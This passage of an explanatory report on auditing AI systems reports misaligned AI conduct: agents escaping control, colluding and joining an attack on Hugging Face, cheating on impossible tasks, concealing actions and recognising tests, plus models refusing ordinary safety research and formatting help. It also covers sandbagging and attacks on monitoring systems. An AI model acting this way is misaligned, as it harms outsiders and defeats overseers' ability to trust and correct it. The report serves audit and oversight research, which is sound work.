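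Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and models sometimes scored above 80% while people using them scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either always right or always wrong about the course of action, whereas real people varied. Benchmarks with simulated customers, such as tau-Bench Airline, may have a similar weakness.

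The participants were not ill, the scenarios covered common conditions, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. Medical training may not close the gap. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

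### Models that recognise a test

A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell a test from real use. Some researchers also use the term for any resulting change in behaviour. An audit needs to measure separately whether the model can recognise a test, what it writes about being in one, and what it then does.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, asked four models to act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

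When the researchers showed both models pairs of transcripts and asked which came from a test, the Opus preview did slightly better in one comparison and about as well in the others, so its lower rate doesn't mean it was worse at recognising tests. Models often raised the possibility of a test, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if everything were real, so a mention doesn't show a settled belief. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but UK AISI could not read its reasoning.

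A difference in how often models mention tests doesn't establish a difference in behaviour. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, so their results can't show whether such mentions are related to sabotage. Frequent mentions do weaken the evidence from good behaviour, since the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often. Infrequent mentions remove one reason for doubt, but a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

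The choice of transcripts also affects the count of how often a model voices suspicion. In UK AISI's set-up, the model running the test could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, and it often did so when the tested model voiced suspicion. The last version of a conversation therefore tended to contain fewer mentions of suspicion than the earlier attempts, so an auditor who received only the last versions would underestimate the rate.

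Heidari and colleagues compared what six open-weight models wrote with their internal activations. They found a pattern of activations that distinguished prompts announcing a real user from prompts announcing an AI evaluator. They then used this pattern to separate ordinary chat messages from questions in an honesty benchmark. They measured the separation by the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a random benchmark question scores as more test-like than a random chat message. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In every model, the AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer.

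Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal signal and the written signs stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random pattern. The internal signal may partly reflect style, since benchmark questions and chat messages differ in many ways. The study also measured only what the models wrote about tests, not whether they did their tasks differently.

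A model may act differently in tests than in real use because quirks of the test prompts affect its output, or because it pursues different aims when it detects signs that it is being observed. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour under test cannot show which explanation is correct. Auditors therefore need to compare the model's behaviour on similar tasks in both settings.

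UK AISI collected its own staff's sessions with Claude Code and reran summaries of their tasks in its test software. The models could hardly tell the reruns from the originals, and the best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, largely because the stakes were unusually high. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because the test still represents real use if an equally high-stakes task would make the model just as suspicious there.

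Real use also showed that the refusals seen in tests can happen in ordinary work. In the tests, the Opus preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. UK AISI's staff twice saw Sonnet 4.5 refuse during their own work, once when they only wanted help formatting text. These two anecdotes are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Whether maintainers accept the code

A coding agent's session may end when it submits a change, but the change is useful only if the project's maintainers accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush, reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. Nobody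 told the maintainers which were which.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After adjustment, the models' pass rate on the automated tests was still about 24 percentage points higher than their approval rate.

The human baseline comes from only 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. METR left this uncertainty out of its confidence intervals. But by its figures, the gap would still be about 16 points if the true baseline were at the bottom of that range, so the main finding looks sound.

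Some of the changes were rejected only for poor style, while others did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since the models had only one attempt and human programmers usually revise their code after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, so the study could not show whether approved code caused problems later.

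### What happened to the patients

Hospital records let auditors follow outcomes further. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a statistical formula rather than a language model, but its logs have a similar limitation, because they contain each patient's risk score but not whether the patient developed sepsis.

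Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured an AUC of 0.63 for telling patients with sepsis from those without, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported at the time.

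Part of the difference came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Timing also mattered, because the researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic's formula included antibiotics among its inputs, so it could identify some patients only after a doctor had begun treating them for infection, when an alert may be correct but comes too late to help.

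Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old model kept running silently in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site.

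| Health system | AUC of the revised model | Score at which it catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Most alerts are false even though the AUC is fairly high, because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 visits in the Michigan sample, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959 visits, or about 163, so only about one in eight flagged visits involved sepsis.

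### How to study a system in use

The sepsis studies use outcome linkage. An auditor first decides what counts as an outcome and how long after the session it may occur, then matches each session or prediction with later records. Cases in which the outcome came before the session or prediction need separate treatment.

The choice of outcome can decide the result, which is why *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compares Epic's revised model under several definitions. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recall a similar dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every group. The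 two sides applied different standards of fairness to the same data.

A system can also change the outcomes used to judge it. In the 2026 study, patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a test for infection and given antibiotics, among other criteria, and an alert might prompt a doctor to do both. Sepsis rates changed little after the new model's introduction, which suggests that this effect was small.

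People who choose to use an AI system may differ from those who don't, so simply comparing their results can mislead. Field trials address this by randomly assigning people, teams or sites to work with or without the system, then comparing the results of their real work. If everyone will eventually get the system, the organisation can introduce it at different sites in a random order. Bean and colleagues used random assignment but fictional illnesses, and they recommend more realistic trials once models succeed with such scenarios. However, trials are slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, when newer models were already in use.

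An average can hide harm to a particular group, so auditors should also compare results between groups of users. Wong and colleagues did this by age, sex, race and ethnicity in 2026. Small groups limit these comparisons. Among MetroHealth's patients in the "other" racial category, only seven visits involved sepsis, far too few for a reliable estimate.

Interviews and observation help explain these numbers. When Bean's team asked participants to justify their choices, two appeared to have treated the model like a person, and one of them wrote that it "seemed pretty confident". Another participant seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions. In a transcript, this would look the same as forgetting to mention a symptom. An auditor who watches people at work can also see when they ignore the system or ask a colleague instead, which the system's logs don't record.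 People can misremember or misreport their reasons, so it's best to check interviews against records of what they did. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the law may require external auditors to interview the people involved.

Vadlamani and colleagues argue that audits should continue after release because systems and their users keep changing. They want auditors to turn each requirement into a measurable limit, estimate the risk that the system is breaking it, and intervene when that risk becomes too high. For a medical chatbot, the limit might be that at most 1% of users with an emergency are told to stay home. The estimate must allow for uncertainty because auditors often learn the true outcomes late or not at all.

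Repeated checks also cause false alarms. If an auditor runs an independent test every week at the usual 5% significance level, a system that always meets the requirement has a 93% chance of failing at least one test in a year. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods for continuous monitoring that control this error. They have not tested their full proposed approach on a deployed system. They also say there are no good benchmarks for how people understand and respond to AI systems, and trials like Bean's are most useful for auditing this.

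Ongoing audits should supplement pre-release tests. Verma and colleagues warn that if auditing begins only after release, repairs may come late and harm can spread in the meantime.

### Are settings too varied?

Vadlamani and colleagues note that teachers who plan lessons with a model use it very differently from programmers who write code with it. Findings about one group may therefore not apply well to the other. Even when a model is used for a single purpose, its performance can vary a lot between places. The AUC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside studies, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

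The four-site study shows that some findings hold across sites better than others. The revised model beat the old one at every site, but the cut-off score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. An auditor can therefore study several settings chosen to differ and report which results hold in all of them. The objection still applies to exact rates, especially since four large health systems are not a random sample of hospitals.

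Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution validate the model locally. This is harder for a small hospital, which would need about 5,000 visits to observe 100 cases if 2% of visits involved sepsis.

### Can auditors follow users without exposing them?

People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and an audit that follows them after a session could reveal more about them than the conversation did. The studies above limited this privacy risk in different ways. Bean and colleagues obtained consent, gave participants invented symptoms and removed their pseudonyms before publishing the data. In the 2026 sepsis study, each health system analysed its own records, and only the results were pooled. UK AISI used its own staff's sessions.

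These protections have drawbacks. People reporting invented symptoms don't feel the fear and urgency of a real emergency, outsiders cannot check individual cases from pooled results, and UK AISI's staff are not typical users. The sepsis researchers did not ask patients for consent, because the institutions' review boards had judged the risk minimal and waived the requirement.

Privacy is a stronger objection to following chatbot users than to linking hospital records. A hospital already holds both the risk score and the later diagnosis, so comparing them reveals little it did not already know. A chatbot company usually doesn't know what a user did after the conversation and would have to collect new personal information to find out. Instead of following every user, an auditor could recruit volunteers to answer a few questions a week later. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the auditor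 should check whether their conversations are similar in topic and length to everyone else's, using statistics the company can produce without releasing any conversations.

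## What access does a wider audit need, and on what terms?

To check whether volunteers resemble other users, an auditor needs statistics that only the chatbot company can produce. Nearly every other method that goes beyond transcripts also depends on the company. Unless a law or contract sets the terms of access, the company decides whether outsiders may run the model, search its training episodes or question its engineers.

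### Why queries alone fall short

When Casper and colleagues argued against black-box audits in 2024, almost all publicly known outside audits of leading models were of that kind. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only query the model. The auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but can't prove that there are none without further assumptions, because no finite set of queries covers every possible input. The auditor also has to guess which inputs matter, and ordinary test questions tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, such as backdoors planted during training. A developer who knows the questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

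White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. With the model's gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, and repeat them until the model fails. This often produces strings of gibberish that a person would never think to try. The auditor can also disturb the model's activations directly. If the model still behaves well, that is stronger evidence of safety than good behaviour on a list of prompts. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training, so auditors can use it to test whether that training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

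Casper and colleagues also expect white-box access to help show that a failure is absent. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier can detect from the model's activations whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative, the model probably can't tailor its answers to that fact. The argument is sound but will rarely apply, because a capable language model's activations almost certainly encode what users say about themselves. If a classifier does detect a user's stated politics, the auditor learns only that pandering is possible and still has to test the model's answers.

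Outside-the-box access helps auditors design tests, spot possible problems and trace them to their source. If a developer has spent weeks finding settings that make fine-tuning work, an auditor who has those settings doesn't need to repeat the search. An auditor who knows the results of internal tests can concentrate on what the developer didn't test. Documents also show how the developer responded to bad results, which an auditor can't learn by querying the model.

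Experiments since 2024 support outside-the-box access more strongly than white-box access. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, investigators who could examine activations still misjudged four of five models. In AuditBench, tools that read activations did worse overall than tools that prompted the model in unusual formats. Casper and colleagues say that deeper access is necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient. They also warn that a weak audit can give the public and regulators false confidence in a system.

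### What each kind of access can prove

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things that a developer might open to an auditor.

| Access to | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps and biases in the data, careless data practices | How the resulting model behaves |
| Training procedure | Questionable choices, such as what training rewarded | How the resulting model behaves |
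| Model skeleton (the architecture and the connections between components, without the weights) | Which components the system has, and whether that matches public claims | How the system behaves |
| Trained model | How this particular system responds | Why the developer built it that way, and what it intended |

The trained model is the only one of the four that provides direct evidence about the system people will use. The same data or procedure can produce many models, so a flaw in either only suggests a flaw in that system. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should always have at least black-box access. It exposes few trade secrets and lets auditors run the same test on different systems and try situations that have not yet arisen.

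The other kinds of access can still give early warning. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the formula could have asked the company much earlier to justify that weight.

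Cen and Alur seem to disagree with Casper and colleagues because they are mostly considering different audits. Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of software that helps employers choose candidates. These audits examine how often the software selects people from each group, which an auditor can measure with queries. Queries are much less useful for finding out why a model attacked another company.

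Cen and Alur also claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. This claim was too strong even in 2024, because a developer can give auditors a different configuration from the one its customers use. It is even harder to defend now that models often recognise tests.

### Who has to prove what?

The amount of access an auditor needs also depends on what people assume before the audit begins. Cen and Alur express this as a statistical test. Let *f* be the system and *g*(*f*) a measure that is zero or less when the system complies with a requirement. An auditor who presumes compliance tests

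$$H_0: g(f) \le 0 \quad\text{against}\quad H_1: g(f) > 0$$

and declares a violation only if the evidence is strong enough to reject *H*₀. An auditor who presumes a violation swaps the two hypotheses, and the developer then has to provide enough evidence to establish compliance.

Suppose a medical chatbot is allowed to give dangerous advice in at most 1% of emergencies, so that *g*(*f*) is its failure rate minus 0.01. The developer gives the auditor 50 randomly chosen answers. Under the presumption of compliance, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs at least three failures to declare a violation. A chatbot that fails 3% of the time would pass this test 81% of the time. The developer therefore has good reason to share as little as possible.

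If the auditor presumes a violation instead, 50 clean answers are too few to overturn that presumption, because a chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time would produce them 61% of the time. To pass, the developer has to supply at least 299 answers if all are clean, and more if any are not, so it benefits from giving the auditor more evidence. Local Law 144 requires "statistically significant" audits without specifying which presumption applies. Cen and Alur point out that an audit can never confirm its starting presumption with statistical significance.

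An auditor can also use their approach to decide what access to request beyond queries, by listing the assumptions behind a calculation and asking for the access needed to test each one. For example, the calculation above assumes that the 50 answers are a random sample of real emergencies. The auditor can't check this by querying the model and needs usage data or an account of how the developer drew the sample.

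### METR's proposal for incidents

Neither paper was written to address autonomous agents that attack outsiders. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to the summary in METR's *Updates*, the post covers the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share their findings.

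The Decoder describes two groups of questions for investigators. The first is about the misbehaviour itself: which models took part and under what conditions, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The second is about its causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

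METR asks for access that matches these questions:

| Access | Its use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | Reproducing the behaviour and varying the circumstances |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Reconstructing what happened |
| Interviews with staff | Learning what the records leave out |
| Running classifiers over training data | Counting similar incidents during training |
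| Ablations, for the most thorough investigations | Testing whether particular data caused the behaviour |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. It also has evidence that such investigations will be needed again. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed non-public information, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

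The proposal would be hard for a company to follow just after a serious failure, when it will want to shut the system down. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and barred its researchers from using it. That is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it also prevents anyone from rerunning the model to find out why it acted as it did. A company could keep such a model encrypted and run it only for investigators, on machines with no outside connection.

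### Two engagements compared

METR soon reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Wijk and colleagues describe the OpenAI terms in detail, and Anthropic briefly summarizes its own agreement.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part | Four incidents, involving seven runs |
| Time | Two days on site at first, six in the end | Eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree |
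| Period | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the data from July 7 or later | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Questions | Seven, agreed on July 29 | No list in the summary |
| Records | Transcripts and message-board data that OpenAI supplied, with no direct search of its systems | "Wide-ranging access" |
| Running the models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Not in the summary |
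| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training and remedies | Out of scope | Not in the summary |
| Publication | METR may describe the scope and terms; OpenAI may redact other non-public information | Not in the summary |

The seven questions for OpenAI covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. They left out three topics from METR's July proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

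The investigators asked about the benchmark at OpenAI's request. The question was fair and the answer was useful, since impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But one OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. The investigators could not follow this up because their terms allowed them to examine causes in the test but not in training.

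The investigators also lacked the access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum. They could not query the main model, although they had more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' reasoning, far more than most outside auditors see. This mattered little for establishing what the agents did in July, but it prevented the kind of resampling that later undermined Anthropic's first account of Mythos 5.

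Critics argued that the team was too small and the scope too narrow for an incident in which agents had gained control of parts of two companies' systems. Some said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators back if it disliked the result. In their view, OpenAI got the credit for an outside investigation without facing full scrutiny. Some wanted a legal duty to admit investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

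Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise an "excellent precedent" and consider it very valuable to bring in outsiders early. OpenAI's staff answered their questions and collected data for them, and the company invited them back twice to address gaps in the data. Each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. If the engagement had ended after the planned two days, they would have had only the selected transcripts, which captured less than a third of the relevant activity.

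The critics are right about the scope. Their charge that OpenAI controlled the findings is harder to support, because the published report includes much that embarrasses the company, such as hundreds of agents joining an attack they had described as unethical. OpenAI had more influence over which questions the investigators could ask, and the return visits depended on its goodwill. A better contract would give investigators the right to request more data after seeing the first batch, and set a deadline for the company to reply.

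Anthropic's terms look more generous than OpenAI's. METR has weeks to study seven runs, and employees who would normally have to keep quiet can speak freely. Anthropic also says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, although the agreement requires both sides to consent to an extension. It is unclear from the summary whether METR can run the internal research model or search the training data, the points on which the OpenAI engagement fell short.

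It is unclear whether METR has published its findings on Anthropic. Its list of updates, which runs to November 5, 2026, doesn't include such a report. But the list also omits the August report on OpenAI, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that the findings are unpublished.

### Trade secrets and redaction

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure probably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model, since it sets out how to build the model. An investigator looking for the cause of a failure will often need the same information.

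Casper and colleagues answer that other industries long ago found ways to protect confidential information during audits. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts that define what they may disclose, and face penalties for leaks. AI companies could host auditors on their own premises, as OpenAI did, so that documents never leave the building. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them and they take what they know with them. But a company can dismiss an employee who breaks the rules, and it's less clear what would deter an outside auditor without a law or a professional body to enforce them.

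Confidentiality creates a different problem for readers, who can't tell what a company removed from a published report. METR addresses this with a redaction summary statement. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions except those they explicitly note. One of these concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. If METR and OpenAI had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, METR would have said in the statement that something was missing.

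Auditors can also review a company's redactions. METR (2025) reviewed those in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that the published version marked them accurately. Such reviews are useful, but they cover only material the auditor saw, so readers can't learn from them about documents the company never provided or topics the contract excluded.

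### Users' privacy

Transcripts from real use contain personal information, and European data protection law requires anyone who handles it to limit that handling to what is necessary and proportionate. Test transcripts raise fewer privacy problems, but the agents in both companies' incidents obtained data about real people, and their transcripts may contain some of it.

Auditors often don't need to read the data. Casper and colleagues describe a flexible query interface, which gives auditors full access to a mock version of the model and data. Auditors write and debug their analysis on the mock version, then submit it for the developer to run on the real model and data. For example, an auditor could write a classifier for dangerous medical advice and receive only the number of conversations it flags.

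This protects users, but the auditor can't notice anything unexpected in the text. Very small counts can also identify people, so the interface should withhold them. The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the program on the complete data. One safeguard is to add some records with known answers and check that the results include them.

### Stolen weights

If an auditor's copy of a model leaked, anyone could run it without safeguards. De facto white-box access avoids this by keeping the weights on the developer's servers. But Casper and colleagues warn that somebody could still calculate the weights from the results of some analyses.

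The calculation can be simple. A typical layer of a language model multiplies a list of input values, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce an output, *y*. Suppose the layer has *d* inputs and the interface shows the auditor both *x* and *y*. With *d* independent pairs placed side by side in tables *X* and *Y*,

$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 such pairs. Since the model processes a separate list of values for each token, one long prompt might supply enough pairs to recover the layer's weights almost exactly. An interface that returns only summaries, such as how strongly a concept registers, reveals far less but supports fewer kinds of analysis.

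Developers will want to refuse some requests for security reasons, and auditors may suspect them of using security as an excuse. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for developers to object to requests and for someone to settle the disputes. They say that designing interfaces both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit is still an open problem. Auditors could instead work directly with the model in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites.

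The auditor's own systems need protection too, since an organisation that works with several developers holds confidential information from each of them. METR treats outputs from unreleased models, hidden chains of thought and credentials for models without safeguards as sensitive. It treats information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents as more sensitive still. METR keeps both kinds behind information barriers, while researchers who work with less sensitive material face fewer restrictions.

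A developer has good reason to ask about an auditor's security before granting deeper access, because auditors attract attackers. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive in either case.

### Cost

The OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 in API credits over six days, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, not counting people's time. The credits are valued at the price OpenAI charges customers, so the computing probably cost the company less.

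The $400,000 figure is a poor guide to what other audits will cost. A set of black-box queries is much cheaper, while an ablation that retrains a large model could cost far more. The sum is also small for a company that trains such models but large for a university group. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford substantial investigations, but few other outside groups are likely to have comparable funds.

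If only the developer can pay, the auditor becomes dependent on it. OpenAI supplied free credits, which covered analysis by an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Auditors would be less dependent if all developers contributed to a shared fund that auditors could use to buy computing power wherever they chose.

### Can the auditor stay independent?

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, which are hired by the company they audit, from third-party auditors, which are not. METR fits neither category neatly because it took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment but worked there with OpenAI's permission, under terms both sides had agreed. An auditor in this position may hesitate to publish harsh findings if it wants to be invited back.

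METR's past work creates another possible conflict. It published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, less than two weeks before agents running on that model joined the message board. In March it had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and an early version of that model was involved in one of the incidents METR agreed to investigate. If METR finds a serious flaw in either model, it may also have to admit that its earlier review missed it. Nothing suggests that this influenced METR's findings, and its knowledge of the companies is an advantage. But the same few people should not be the only ones who evaluate models before release and investigate them after an incident.

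Financial auditing deals with such conflicts by law. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set rules for auditors' independence after a series of accounting scandals, and a public board oversees audit firms. The EU's Digital Services Act bars an auditor from examining the same large platform for more than ten consecutive years. AI auditing would need more qualified organisations before a similar limit could work, because a developer forced to change auditors today would have few to choose from.

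Auditors also have an interest in the demand for audits. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the safety-testing company UL Solutions contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and several people who wrote the case against black-box audits worked at Apollo. Their arguments may still be correct, and people who do this work know best what they lack. But this interest is a reason to ask for evidence that auditors find more problems with deeper access, such as the comparisons in AuditBench.

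### Matching access to the claim

Not every audit needs all of this access. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, so that readers can interpret the result, and want access to increase with the level of scrutiny people expect. Brundage and colleagues turn this idea into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require deeper access and let readers take less on trust.

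The same reasoning applies to individual claims:

| Claim | Least access that can support it | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives dangerous advice in at most 1% of cases of a certain kind | Queries to the version in use | That the test cases resemble real ones |
| A little further training does not restore a dangerous ability | Fine-tuning, directly or through an interface | That nobody will find a better training method |
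| Training rewarded the behaviour behind an incident | Training episodes with their rewards | That the stored episodes are complete |
| The records of an incident are complete | Logs from a source the developer does not control | That the outside source recorded everything relevant |

A developer can use this approach to refuse access that a claim doesn't require. The approach also limits what the developer may say afterwards. If it only lets auditors query the system, it can't advertise the result as proof that the system's training was sound.

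Some evidence suggests that deeper access leads to firmer conclusions. In a progress report, METR (2026) says that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access allowed it to state an upper limit on the risk from AI companies' agents, without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR was judging its own work, in a report to the people who fund it. It also found that it could periodically repeat this kind of company-wide assessment, which it considers more promising for misalignment risks than examining one model at its release.

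Some audits examine a narrow question in depth. In exercises that METR published in March and October 2026, its staff spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and then, with a Redwood employee, at OpenAI. They found several new vulnerabilities each time. Nobody could have found these by querying a public model, but the staff didn't need the companies' entire training data either.

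### What the law compels

Most legal duties to audit AI concern particular uses. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may not use automated hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary. The law doesn't specify how the auditor gets access to the software. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The EU AI Act provides for assessments of high-risk systems before they go on the market, and in some cases the provider may carry out the assessment itself.

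The EU AI Act also gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

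These articles allow far deeper access than black-box queries, but only the Commission can use them, so a group such as METR gets no right of its own to enter a company. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so it is uncertain whether Article 92 would apply to an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models partly fills this gap for companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter commits them to having independent outside evaluators test their most capable models unless, for example, a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

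Other laws limit what auditors may see or disclose. California's consumer privacy law requires risk assessments from some businesses but lets them withhold trade secrets. The Digital Services Act requires auditors to keep what they learn confidential. These limits still allow the arrangements that Casper and colleagues recommend, in which an auditor sees sensitive material but can't take it away or publish it.

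Both of METR's incident investigations depended on agreements that the companies chose to sign. OpenAI could have offered only two days, and Anthropic could have kept its employees' confidentiality rules in force.
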